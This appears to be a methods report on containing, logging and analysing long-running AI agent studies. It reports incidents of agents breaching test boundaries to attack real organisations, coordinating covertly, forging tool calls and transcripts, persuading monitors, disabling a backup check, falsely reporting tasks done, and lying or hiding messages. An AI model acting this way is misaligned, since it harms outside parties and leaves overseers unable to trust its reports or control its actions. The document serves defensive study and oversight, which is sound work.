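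OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 of them had managed to communicate with each other. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. More than 50 agents had joined within a few hours of the first message, and agents that OpenAI started two or three days later also joined. The exact figures are uncertain because METR had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, and it describes them as often unreliable.

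Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviews 141,006 test runs. In six of them, models reached the internet and, between them, gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open, and neither Anthropic nor the outside company that built the tests knew.

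The first review missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. So a misconfiguration of this kind went unnoticed for about as long as the example study would last.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the attacks. In July it attributed them largely to the models' belief that everything they reached was part of a simulation. It later concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have relied on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Researchers who run a partly real environment can't count on agents to work out which parts are real. They can at least avoid adding to the confusion, for example by making sure a fictional target doesn't have the same name as a real company, as it did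 in one of the tests.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but in several cases the outcome had depended on an alert human. No agent tried to break out of the virtual machines. The agents acted through internet access that AISI had deliberately granted so that they could download tools, and AISI did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models became more capable.

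Impossible tasks played a part in several of these cases. According to METR, the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given an unsolvable task by mistake. AISI found that faulty prompts had led some of its agents to think their task was impossible, although others misbehaved even with a solvable task. In the January incident, the model broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task. A six-month study will produce impossible tasks by accident, for instance when a password expires on day 90 and nobody renews it. Agents need a permitted way to stop and report that they are stuck.

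### Leakage between worlds

A leak between worlds can ruin a study even if it harms no one outside it. If a message from world A reaches world B on day 20, any later similarity between them may come from that message, so the researchers should count them as one world from then on.

Connections between worlds greatly weaken what the example study can claim. If a behaviour appears in none of four independent worlds, the upper limit for the share of worlds in which it would appear is 53%. If two of the four were connected from the start, only three independent worlds remain, and the limit rises to 63% (1 − 0.05^(1/3)). If all four were connected, it is 95%, which rules out almost nothing. A late leak does less damage because the worlds were separate until then, so the researchers need to know the date of first contact.

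METR took a random sample of 30 OpenAI agents from its transcripts and found that nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Counting those nine as separate cases of the same behaviour would count one agent's influence nine times.

Live access can connect worlds even if they never run at the same time. One of AISI's agents left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. AISI says that the 19 actions were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained line of activity. The count of ten runs out of 122 is therefore correct but a poor basis for estimating how often this would happen again. Running worlds one after another keeps them separate only if the researchers remove what earlier agents left outside before starting the next world. AISI needed help from GitHub,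 the software-sharing site where the messages were, to remove them.

People can also carry information between worlds. If the same researcher answers email from agents in two worlds, a tip that worked in one may end up in the other. Separate staff would be safest, but a small team could instead write its replies from a fixed script.

### Testing the boundary before the run

Anthropic's misconfiguration shows why researchers should test a boundary directly instead of waiting for an agent to find a gap. Anthropic's first review found unauthorised access in about one run in 23,500. At that rate, 1,000 trial runs would have had about a 4% chance of including a case. Trying to reach an outside address from each machine would have taken seconds, and Anthropic says that carefully checking all internet paths beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

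Simple checks don't find every weakness, so Anthropic also asks testers to have the model examine the environment and then try to escape, under close human supervision. If the model succeeds, it must stop and report it. The trial takes place without internet access, ideally inside a second isolated environment. For a longitudinal study, the trial should use copies of the agents that are discarded afterwards, so that the agents in the study don't start with memories of the environment's boundaries.

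Anthropic wants the configuration verified before every evaluation. A 180-day study would then be checked only once, at the start, which is not enough. Researchers should repeat the automatic checks daily and the full test after any software change, using copies of the environment so that the agents see nothing unusual.

The wording of the prompt also matters. Anthropic now recommends instructions ("You should not access the internet") over claims ("You do not have internet access"), because a claim can be false. An instruction changes the study somewhat, since agents that stay inside the boundary may only be obeying it, but it lets researchers tell disobedience from misunderstanding. Software should enforce the limit in either case. In *Emergence World*, the program that ran the town refused a vote from any agent that wasn't at the town hall, whatever the agent wrote. The bans on violence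 and arson were only written rules, and some agents broke them.

### Watching from outside the agents' reach

Agents that control their own machines for months may alter anything stored there, including the evidence. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) concludes that researchers should treat an agent's transcripts and reasoning as untrusted input, and the systems that record them as critical to security. AISI's software for running tests already sits outside the agent's environment and sends commands into it. Researchers should also keep the network log outside, where no agent can edit it.

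Even when an agent can't tamper with a monitor, it may be able to persuade it. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning persuaded them that the environment was simulated. An alarm that goes off whenever data is sent to an unapproved address doesn't depend on the agent's explanation. AISI's alert came from general monitoring of this kind, which detected data leaving one of its systems in an unusual way.

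Operators also need to detect and stop unsanctioned actions quickly. AISI's agents began taking such actions on 25 July, but the alert came on 28 July. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, and is now building real-time monitoring that can block actions. In a separate OpenAI case that Rein links to, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began a review three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Somebody on duty needs the authority to cut a world's connection immediately. The stopping rules should determine whether the world then continues.

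### Deciding in advance who is told

When isolation fails, the people affected may not know. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic stopped its tests on 23 July, identified the three incidents the next day, and notified the organisations on the 27th. The office of US Rep. Casar (2026) objected that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

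A study's plan should name who will investigate an incident and who will contact affected people, the operators of any outside services, the company that supplies the model, and the institution responsible for the research, with a deadline for each contact. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR thinks a full independent investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could supply basic facts sooner. Investigators would want to know which safeguards were active and how the agent's reasoning developed. They might also want to test whether the agent would have gone further under other conditions, which requires its saved state. Whoever cuts the connection should therefore save a copy of the environment before shutting it down or cleaning it up.

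## What to record, and how to keep the record trustworthy

The record has to keep what agents overwrite, because a saved copy of an environment shows its state when somebody cut the connection but not how it got that way. If researchers stopped the backup agent's world on day 60 and had only that copy, they would find a rule against checking backups and a long log of successful runs. They would find little sign of the full disk that started this, because the agent left that episode out when it condensed its notes.

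### What each layer can answer

| Layer of the record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Full model inputs and outputs | What information did the model have when it acted, and what did it write? |
| Visible reasoning, or a summary of it | What explanation did the model write before acting? |
| Tool calls with their results | What did the agent do, and what came back? |
| Every version of memory and instruction files | When did a rule first appear, and who wrote it? |
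| Snapshots of the environment | Did the action have the effect the agent reported? |
| Network traffic | What entered or left the environment? |
| Interventions | Could the researchers have caused the change? |
| Exact model and scaffold versions | Was it still the same agent? |

In the backup case, the tool calls show that the agent turned off the check on day 3, and a snapshot from that night shows the full disk. Successive versions of the notes show that the rule was added and that its explanation was later removed.

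Model inputs take up the most space in a trace, and researchers can sometimes rebuild them later instead of saving them. In *Emergence World*, the scaffold assembles a new prompt every turn from fixed text and current database entries, such as the agent's memories and credits. Akkil and colleagues say that anyone with the template, the agent's role and the state of the world at that turn can reconstruct the prompt. This works only if the record includes the state for every turn and any changes to the template. Researchers should also save the text agents write outside tool calls, even though the *Emergence World* prompt tells agents that nobody will ever see it.

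Instruction files are worth recording because a change in an agent's behavior counts as drift only if no change in its instructions explains it. In *Agents of Chaos*, the scaffold inserted several such files into every model input, and the agents could edit all of them, including their own operating instructions. An agent that seems to have drifted may be following instructions it rewrote weeks earlier.

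A chat log misses much of this. By default, the scaffold in that study wakes each agent every 30 minutes and suppresses its reply if the agent finds nothing to do. On that schedule, the example study would include about 346,000 check-ins (48 a day for 7,200 agent-days), most of which would not appear in the chat.

Researchers can easily forget to record their own actions. Shapira and colleagues describe an owner who saw two agents replying to each other, apparently without end, and shut one down in a panic. It later turned out that a user had been stepping in every few messages to keep them going. A log that named the sender of every message would have quickly shown this.

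### An agent's account against the state of the system

In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher gave a fictional password to an agent called Ash, which agreed to keep it secret. The researcher, who was not Ash's owner, then asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After she insisted and twice approved a drastic solution, it reset its email program and reported that the reset was complete and the secret was gone. Its owner then checked the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there; the reset had only removed Ash's own access to it.

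A snapshot of Ash's machine would have seemed to confirm the claim, because the email set-up there had disappeared, but the mailbox itself was on the provider's server. To settle such a case, researchers have to turn the agent's report into a statement they can check ("the message with this ID is no longer in the mailbox") and query the system that stores the data, using software the agent can't control. Daily snapshots may come too late, since someone can delete and restore a file within hours, so it would be better to run the query whenever an agent reports an important task as done.

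The check shows that a report is false, but not why. Ash may have misunderstood what the reset did, and its tool results would help to establish whether it had. Incomplete reports are also common enough to be a nuisance. When someone asked another agent for all the emails from a 12-hour window, it listed six. When the same person asked it to check again, it found 18.

In *Emergence World*, the equivalent of the mailbox is a ledger of the agents' credits. In the world where all ten agents ran on Claude, Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases in which an agent begged others for credits, saying it had none, while the ledger showed that it had some. In the mixed world, the town hall rejected a proposal, and 37 hours later an agent announced that it had passed. The records also showed that some reports of theft were true after software had flagged them as made up. But nine of the 28 statements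 flagged as deceptive in the mixed world couldn't be checked, because they were about stories the agents had made up together, and a state record can only be used to check claims about things that someone chose to record.

### How large the record gets

Two Claude-backed agents in the mixed world took 8,168 actions in 15 days, or about 270 per agent per day. At that rate, the 40 agents of the example study would take about two million actions in 180 days (272 × 40 × 180 = 1.96 million), though agents doing other work might be more or less busy. Three agents in the same world that ran on Grok took 2,277 actions between them. If all three lasted the full 15 days, that is about 51 per agent per day, or roughly 360,000 for the whole study. Their true daily rate was probably higher, because most agents in that world died before the end.

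The text is small enough to store in full. If each action needs one model call with a 200-kilobyte input (an invented but plausible figure), two million calls produce 400 gigabytes. Most of each input repeats the previous one, so storing only the new part would take far less space.

Snapshots take up more space. Each agent in *Agents of Chaos* had 20 gigabytes of disk space. Copying 40 full disks of that size every day for 180 days would take 144 terabytes. If only 1% of each disk changes per day, saving one full copy of each disk and then only the daily changes would take about 2.2 terabytes, which fits on a single ordinary drive. Researchers therefore have little reason to save space by dropping layers.

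### Keeping the record out of the agents' reach

The programs that carry out tool calls should write the log, because text in a transcript may look like a tool result without being one. Some agents in the OpenAI incident forged tool calls in their transcripts, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), and some major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data.

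The log should be kept in append-only storage, which allows new entries but prevents changes to old ones or their deletion. The storage should run on a separate machine, under an account whose password never appears in the agents' environment. An agent's own diary can't replace this log. The scaffold in *Agents of Chaos* kept daily notes that were meant to be append-only, but the agents could modify them like any other file. If the log stops accepting entries, the scaffold should pause the world and record the pause as an intervention.

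Administrators can still alter storage they control, so researchers also need a way to detect changes. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a piece of data, and almost any change to the data produces a different string. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the previous hash:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

In a hash-chained log, anyone who edits an entry from day 3 has to recompute every hash since then. If the researchers send the latest hash to an outside colleague every evening, the recomputed hashes won't match the ones the colleague holds. The chain proves that an entry hasn't changed since someone wrote it, but not that the entry was true or that every event was logged. To check for false or missing entries, researchers can compare independent counts, such as the number of model calls in the log and the number on the model company's bill.

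Comparing records from different layers requires clocks that agree. If the network log's clock runs two minutes slow, an agent will seem to have uploaded a file before it decided to. All machines should synchronise their clocks with the same time server, and each log should number its entries so that their order within the log is clear even if the clocks disagree. A study with a simulated clock needs to record both real and simulated time in every entry.

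Deleting records too early can destroy evidence. Anthropic found its January 2026 incident in August, in transcripts that a 90-day deletion rule would have removed. But keeping records of agents that use real accounts means keeping working passwords and the private messages of people who never agreed to take part. A reasonable compromise is to encrypt the original, limit access to a few named people, set a fixed date for deleting it, and make a redacted copy for everyone else. When the study ends, researchers should cancel every password the agents used, because redaction will probably miss some.

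### When the reasoning is summarised or hidden

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but the companies that host them often return only a summary of it, and some models produce no reasoning. The Grok agents in *Emergence World* ran on a version without reasoning, so their actions are the only evidence of why they acted as they did.

Suppose the backup agent's full reasoning on day 3 was that the check seemed to be causing the failure, but the summary records only that the agent adjusted the settings and tried again. The analyst can still see that the agent turned off the check, but can't tell whether it made an honest misdiagnosis or took a shortcut to finish the job. The remedies would differ, because a better error message might prevent the misdiagnosis, but an agent that takes shortcuts would probably find another one.

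Even a model's full reasoning is weak evidence, as Anthropic found when it relied on its models' stated beliefs to explain the 2026 incidents. Instructions also shape what a model writes. The prompt in *Emergence World* told agents not to mention their tools or inner workings in their "speech or thoughts", so the absence of these topics from the reasoning is not evidence that the agents didn't consider them.

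Messages between agents can also become hard to follow. Emergence, the company behind *Emergence World*, said that agents in a second experiment developed a language that human observers struggled to understand, and that they tried to conceal what they were doing (Barkley, 2026, *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*). That makes the record of actions and their effects more valuable, because observers can identify a transferred credit or a deleted file without understanding the agents' messages. Researchers can best use the agents' reasoning to decide where to look and what to test.

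### Restoring a saved state and running it again

Researchers can test an explanation for a behaviour by returning the agents to a point before the behaviour appeared and letting them continue. A checkpoint is a complete saved state of a world, and a branch is a run that starts from one. The checkpoint has to include every agent's disk, running programs, working text, memory, scheduled jobs and unread messages, all from the same moment. If the software saves one agent before it sends a message and the recipient after the message arrives, the recipient will get the message twice in every branch. Researchers therefore have to pause the world briefly while they save it.

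In the backup case, researchers might want to know when the habit of skipping checks became nearly inevitable. They run ten branches from the evening of day 2, before the disk filled up, and ten from the evening of day 4, after the agent had written its note, and continue them all to day 60. In this invented example, agents skip the check on day 60 in one of the first ten branches and nine of the second ten. The 95% confidence intervals are about 0.3% to 45% and 55% to 99.7%. So the events of those two days largely determined the later behaviour, at least in this world. The twenty branches don't show how often the disk would fill up in other worlds.

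The 20 branches would take about 11,400 agent-days, more than the 7,200 of the original study. A short branch takes far fewer but answers a narrower question. Researchers can restore only the backup agent to its state on a given evening, run that night's backup 20 times, and count how often it skips the check. If the habit persisted once it had formed, they can find the night it began in about six steps by halving the search period each time, trying day 31, then day 16 or day 45, and so on.

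No branch repeats the original exactly, even when a recorded feed replaces live inputs. Switching off the randomness in a model's word choices doesn't always help, because a hosted model can return slightly different results depending on what other requests the same computer is processing. A checkpoint also excludes anything outside the environment. If researchers had restored Ash's machine to the day before the reset, the agent would have had its email program back, but the mailbox would still have held everything that had arrived since.

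The model itself may become unavailable. Akkil and colleagues, who warn that companies retire models, promise only to name the closest successor, but a result from a successor is evidence about a different agent. Shapira and colleagues used both Claude Opus, which only its developer can supply, and Kimi K2.5, whose weights are public. Anyone who saves a copy of the Kimi weights can keep running branches for years.

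Because of these differences, researchers should always run some branches in which they change nothing. If unchanged branches end up far apart, a difference between a changed branch and the original is only weak evidence that the change had an effect.

Software can also play back a run by feeding the recorded outputs into the scaffold in place of a live model. If the final state doesn't match the saved one, the record is missing something. But playback can't show what would have happened under different conditions, because the model produced the recorded outputs in response to the original ones.

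### What three projects have released

Outside researchers can already work with records from *Emergence World*, *Agents of Chaos* and the AI Village, which AI Digest has run since 2 April 2025. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* is by far the largest of the three. The July 2026 version contains about 1.14 million steps of computer use, most with a screenshot, and 165,000 memories that agents wrote for themselves.

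| | *Emergence World* | *Agents of Chaos* | AI Village |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 15 days in each of five worlds | About two weeks | More than a year |
| Main contents | Prompts, configuration and replays; logs promised | Full chat log, with agent sessions for individual cases | Events, chat, computer use, memories and goals |
| Main gap | One representative run per world | Few actions that humans did not initiate | Exact prompts and scaffold code |
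| Access | Non-commercial licence | Public website | Application, reviewed by hand |

Akkil and colleagues say they release logs and tool-call traces for the representative runs, but on 13 June 2026 the project's public page still listed the tool-call data as "Coming Soon". The release leaves out the other runs of each configuration, so outsiders can't measure how much the results vary by chance.

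The logs from *Agents of Chaos* are well suited to studying single incidents closely. For many cases, the paper links to both the conversation and the agent's own session, so a reader can compare what an agent told people with the commands it ran.

Only the AI Village covers enough time for researchers to look for change over months. AI Digest publishes a dated list of changes to prompts, tools, memory and models, and advises researchers to read it before drawing conclusions about behaviour over time. It also warns that agents misreport events and that its daily summaries contain errors, because the model that wrote them couldn't see inside the computer sessions. It doesn't publish the raw model calls, but may give them to vetted researchers. If researchers suspect that an old memory led an agent to act, they can therefore confirm from the public files that the memory existed but, for most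 agents, not that it was in the text the model read.

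## Sampling and labelling behaviour from a record too large to read

The example study would leave a record of about two million actions. Someone who read one action every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need almost 700 working days to finish. Researchers therefore read a small part themselves and have a judge model search the rest. The part they read may be unrepresentative, and the judge model may mislabel what they don't read.

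### Four ways to watch a group

Biologists have the same difficulty, because one observer can't follow forty baboons at once. In *Observational Study of Behavior*, Altmann (1974) compared their methods for deciding what to record. She suspected that many researchers chose a method without realising they were making a choice, even though each method can answer only certain questions. Four of the methods can also be used on agent traces.

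| Method | With animals | With agent traces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad libitum | Note whatever seems worth noting | Browse, and follow up whatever looks interesting | Conspicuous behaviour fills the notes |
| Focal | Follow one animal for a set period and record all its actions of chosen kinds | Read everything one randomly chosen agent did on a randomly chosen day | Shows little of what the others did meanwhile |
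| Scan | Note what every animal is doing at preset moments | Label what all forty agents are doing at preset moments | Brief events fall between the scans |
| Event | Record every occurrence of a chosen behaviour in the group | Search the whole record for a chosen behaviour | Works only if the observer can't miss an occurrence |

With focal sampling, the observer sees situations that nobody would otherwise watch. A researcher browsing the backup agent's traces would see a series of successful runs and move on, but a focal sample from almost any night after day 3 would include the command that turns off the check.

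Scan sampling is best for measuring how agents spend their time. If agents are waiting for a reply in 300 of 1,000 scans, they spend about 30% of their time waiting. Altmann needed 45 to 60 seconds to scan about 40 baboons, while software can record the state of 40 agents at the same instant. But an hourly scan has a one-in-3,600 chance of catching a deletion that takes one second.

Event sampling gives true rates as long as the behaviour is easy to notice. Altmann could record every baboon fight in which an animal called out, but not every silent threat. In agent traces, a search finds every call to a tool named "delete", but it can't find every lie, because no particular tool call accompanies lying.

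Sampling at random moments can also favour long episodes. Suppose half of all disputes between agents last an hour and the other half last ten minutes. A researcher who picks random moments and reads any dispute under way will find a long one six times as often as a short one. Sampling from a list of dispute start times avoids this.

*Recording methods* (Bateson, 2012) separates sampling rules, which specify whom to watch and when, from recording rules, which specify how to write down what happens. An agent study needs both a sampling rule, such as "two random agent-days per world per week", and a recording rule, such as "count a false claim once, however many agents receive it". Researchers with a full trace can apply all four methods to the same day, whereas biologists can't go back and watch a different animal.

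### Why striking episodes are over-reported

Altmann's own baboon data once showed a peak in social behaviour around midday, possibly because observers were more likely to take a break at midday if nothing interesting was going on. The middays they recorded would then have been mostly lively.

Researchers who open a trace when something seems to be happening will overestimate how common such events are. Suppose agents quarrel on 72 of the example study's 7,200 agent-days, or 1%. Quarrels attract attention, so the researchers read half of those days but only 2% of the others. They therefore read 36 days with a quarrel and about 143 without, which makes quarrels seem to occur on 20% of days. Reading more days chosen in the same way doesn't help, because the share with quarrels stays the same.

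Some biologists tried to correct for this bias afterwards by measuring how often each animal was in view and adjusting their counts. Altmann objected that this could make the bias worse, because visibility depends on what an animal is doing. A long chase, for example, brings both animals into view, even if they are usually shy. Correcting for how much an agent writes would raise the same problem, because one correction would not be right for every kind of behaviour.

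Browsing also misses rare, inconspicuous behaviour. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reported that its staff ran 16 models in the AI Village for dozens to hundreds of hours each and never noticed an agent state an intent to lie and then lie. A systematic search later found 64 cases.

The remedy is to choose a random sample of agents, days and times before the run starts, and to calculate rates only from those samples. Researchers should still write down striking episodes they come across because, as Altmann says of ad libitum notes, these are useful for ideas and for recording rare but important events.

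### A rare behaviour and a fairly good judge

A random sample is unbiased, but it is a poor way to find rare behaviour. If one action in 10,000 is an unauthorised deletion, the record of two million actions contains about 200. A random sample of 5,000 actions has a 39% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9999^5,000).

A judge model can label all two million. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean actions that it correctly leaves alone. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98.5%, the judge would produce:

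- 160 correct flags (80% of 200)
- 29,997 false flags (1.5% of 1,999,800)

That makes about 30,200 flags, and 0.5% of them are correct. The judge labels 98.5% of all actions correctly, but someone checking its flags would have to read nearly 190 to find each deletion. If the researchers published the share of flagged actions as their result, they would overstate the true rate 150-fold.

The relative error is much smaller for common behaviours. If agents ask each other for help in 20% of actions, the same judge would flag 17.2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge overstates the frequency of any behaviour rarer than (1 − specificity)/(2 − specificity − sensitivity) and understates the frequency of any behaviour more common than that. For this judge, the threshold is 7%.

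### Correcting the count, and when the correction fails

Doctors who screen for rare diseases have the same trouble. Rogan and Gladen, in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave an adjustment. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for judge models. Let θ be the true share of actions that show the behaviour, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. The share of actions that the judge flags is then

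p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

The first term is the correct flags and the second the false ones. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example, p is 0.0150785, and the formula returns 0.0000785/0.785 = 0.0001. This is correct only because the specificity is exactly 98.5%, a figure researchers have to estimate from a limited number of human labels.

| Specificity the researchers assume | Estimated deletions among two million actions |
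|---|---|
| 98.4% | −2,351 |
| 98.5% (true value) | 200 |
| 98.6% | 2,744 |

An error of 0.1 percentage points in the specificity shifts the estimate by about thirteen times the true rate. To know the specificity to within 0.1 points, with 95% confidence, people would have to label about 57,000 clean actions. To reduce the error to the size of the true rate, they would have to label more than nine million, several times the number in the whole record.

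The correction is practical for common behaviour. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the judge marks 30% of items as correct, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. About 200 human labels are then enough for a confidence interval less than ten percentage points wide. They also advise labelling a small pilot set first, then adding labels where they narrow the interval most. For rare behaviour, that means nearly all the added labels should go to clean actions.

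A judge's error rates can also depend on whose work it is judging, which complicates comparisons. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) summarises a judge's quality as J = sensitivity + specificity − 1, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. When the model Mistral Large marked answers to biology questions, its J was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates could make a comparison less accurate, and in one case it put the better model clearly behind. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before trusting any shared correction.

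In a long study, the same thing could happen between months. The example study produces about 333,000 actions a month, including 33 deletions. If the agents' notes and messages become more cryptic and the judge's specificity falls from 98.5% to 98.4%, the judge will produce about 333 more false flags a month. A chart of flags would then show a rise ten times as large as the real number of deletions, even though deletions had not increased. This can happen even with a reasonably good J, which in this example is 0.785 at first and 0.784 later. Researchers therefore need human labels from every period they want to compare.

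### Human checks in strata

Researchers can learn more from the same number of labels by concentrating on the actions most likely to be real cases. In stratified sampling, they divide the record into groups, called strata, and check a random sample from each. To estimate the total number of real cases, they multiply the share of real cases in each sample by the size of its stratum and add up the results. The multiplication corrects for differences in sampling rate, so they can sample more heavily from strata where real cases are more likely.

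A second judge can sort flagged actions into useful strata. For example, it might read each action together with the hour before and after it, keeping 90% of the correct flags and rejecting 98% of the false ones.

| Stratum | Actions | Real cases | Actions people check | Real cases they can expect to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both judges | 744 | 144 | All | 144 |
| Flagged by the first judge only | 29,413 | 16 | 2,000 | About 1 |
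| Not flagged | 1,969,843 | 40 | 3,000 | Probably none |

With 5,744 labels, the researchers get 144 confirmed deletions. A simple random sample of about the same size would probably have contained none. This assumes that the two judges make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if they run on the same model.

The last row is the weak point because, by the rule of three, finding no deletions in 3,000 unflagged actions still allows for almost 2,000 missed ones. An accurate report would give 144 confirmed cases and say that the true number could be far higher. To measure what the judge misses, researchers can insert realistic invented deletions into a copy of the traces and count how many the judge flags. With 200 of these, they would know its sensitivity to within about six percentage points, though only for the kinds of deletion they invented.

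Stratified sampling is also useful when there is no judge. Some agents in *Emergence World* were far busier than others, so a random sample of actions would come mostly from the busy ones. Sampling a fixed number of actions from each agent in each month prevents that.

### Auditing deception flags in *Emergence World*

Akkil and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash all 70,489 actions from their five worlds, in batches of 50, and asked it which broke the rules. They then checked each action it flagged as deceptive against the credit ledger, the voting records and the action log.

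| World | Confirmed | Wrong | Impossible to check | All deception flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 18 (and 11 declared experiments) | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Mixed | 12 | 7 | 9 | 28 |
| Gemini | 5 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Grok | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the mixed world, 12 of the 28 flags (43%) were confirmed as correct, and the share would rise to 75% if all nine uncheckable claims were lies. For the Gemini world, the range is 31% to 81%. Among the flags that Akkil and colleagues could settle, about 63% were correct in each world.

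Some of the mistakes would have made a report seriously misleading. The raw count of lies includes an agent in the Gemini world truthfully reporting a theft and an arson. All four flags against Claude-backed agents in the mixed world were for openly offering credits in return for votes, which may be improper but isn't a lie. Akkil and colleagues write that ten of the twelve confirmed deceptions came from Gemini-backed agents and that all three flags against Grok-backed agents were confirmed. Those add up to thirteen, so at least one of the figures is wrong.

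The classifier raised few false flags. Across all worlds, 14 flags were wrong and 17 could not be checked, so false flags made up between 0.02% and 0.04% of actions. At that rate, two million actions would produce roughly 400 to 900 false flags instead of 30,000. One likely reason is that the classifier was told in its prompt that most entries are not violations and that it should flag only clear breaches. Such caution usually leads to more missed violations.

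We don't know how many cases the classifier missed. It flagged every call to the tools for punching, stealing and arson, but those are the easiest cases, and catching them doesn't show how well it detects lies. It received at most 300 characters of detail per action and no context from outside the batch. Nine batches failed for technical reasons, and the software recorded all 50 actions in each as clean. The classifier also belongs to the same model family as the agents in the Gemini world, which may have made it less likely to flag their actions. Akkil and colleagues therefore call their counts lower bounds.

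The counts also depend on how incidents are recorded. An agent that sent the same false plea for credits to five others received five flags, and the 29 flags in the Claude world came from only about six episodes. Attempts and completed acts also need separate counts. Agents in the Grok world made about 25 offers to buy votes, but only two completed trades can be confirmed from the records of all five worlds.

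### Searching the AI Village for stated intent

Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that AI Digest reviewed 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning for cases in which an agent stated an intent to fabricate information and then did so. It found 64, about one in 1,700 summaries. The agents had, for example, reported made-up web addresses or actions they never took.

These 64 cases are strong because the agent's stated intent matches what it did, which rules out most innocent explanations. They don't measure how often agents deceive people, because agents also said many false things without stating any intent. When o3 couldn't find real data, it habitually made up placeholder data, then forgot that the data was invented. Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to outside organisations, and most contained invented claims about partnerships or users, so these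 emails alone far outnumber the 64 cases.

The search can't show whether the agents behind those emails meant to deceive. An agent may mislead someone without writing down a plan, or the plan may have been in the full reasoning but not in the summary. Tekofsky gives no estimate of how many cases the search missed.

One in 1,700 also doesn't work as a rate, because most summaries concern moments when an agent had no reason to make anything up. A more informative denominator would be the number of times an agent had to report something it didn't know or hadn't done. Each model had a single instance with one continuous memory, so ten cases from one model might all come from the same mistaken note in that memory. Tekofsky calls the Village's events existence proofs, and the 64 cases are best read that way.

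### Finding behaviour nobody defined in advance

Both searches started from a definition of deception. A judge can't count a kind of behaviour that nobody has thought of yet, and it may force unfamiliar behaviour into the nearest category. The vote-buying flags are examples, as are the eleven flags in the Claude world that Akkil and colleagues set aside. In those eleven cases, agents had spread claims they knew to be false as part of declared experiments on how the others would react. Whether a sanctioned experiment counts as deception depends on the definition, and the question came up only because people read the flags.

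Open coding, a method from the social sciences, starts without categories. Researchers read a random sample of agent-days and describe each notable episode in a few plain words, such as "copied a rule from another agent without testing it". Once descriptions start to recur, the researchers merge similar ones into categories. Open coding is slow, but it is the method most likely to find something unexpected in ordinary-looking work.

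Clustering covers more of the record than people could read. Software represents each episode as a list of numbers, with similar wording giving similar numbers, and groups the episodes that are closest. People then read a few episodes from each group. The groups often reflect topic more than behaviour, so honest and dishonest reports about backups are likely to end up in the same group. A behaviour that occurs in only 200 of two million episodes can also easily go unnoticed within a larger group.

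Anomaly search looks for departures from the usual pattern, such as the first use of a tool or a message to a new address. It works better for sudden events than for gradual drift. By day 40, the backup agent usually skips the check, so comparing its behaviour with the previous week would show nothing odd, while comparing it with the first two days would show the change.

Newer tools combine several of these steps. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, searches agent transcripts for behaviour the user describes in ordinary language, then groups the results. Anthropic's Clio has a model summarise each conversation, clusters the summaries and names each cluster. These tools make it much quicker to find candidates, but language models write the summaries and labels, so people still have to check them against the original traces.

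A new category needs to be counted in a fresh sample, because the episodes that suggested it will make it look too common. Suppose researchers read 200 agent-days and notice 50 different patterns, each of which really occurs on 1% of days. They should see each pattern on about two days, but there is a better than even chance that at least one will turn up on six or more, and they are likely to write about that one. If they define it and count it in another 200 random agent-days, they should expect to find it on about two.

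Ideally, researchers would set the second sample aside before anyone starts reading. A second sample from the same world is enough to estimate how common a behaviour was there, but to find out whether it arises elsewhere, they need worlds they haven't yet explored. In the example study, they could search for new categories in two worlds and keep the other two for testing, though that leaves only two worlds where the behaviour could recur.

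### Agreement between labellers

A category is only useful if different people apply it in the same way. Altmann shows that the question of whether male monkeys are more aggressive than females is vague, because "more aggressive" might mean that they spend more time fighting, start more fights or fight more dangerously. The question of whether agents became more deceptive is just as vague. A written definition should specify what counts as one case and include examples that fall just inside and just outside it.

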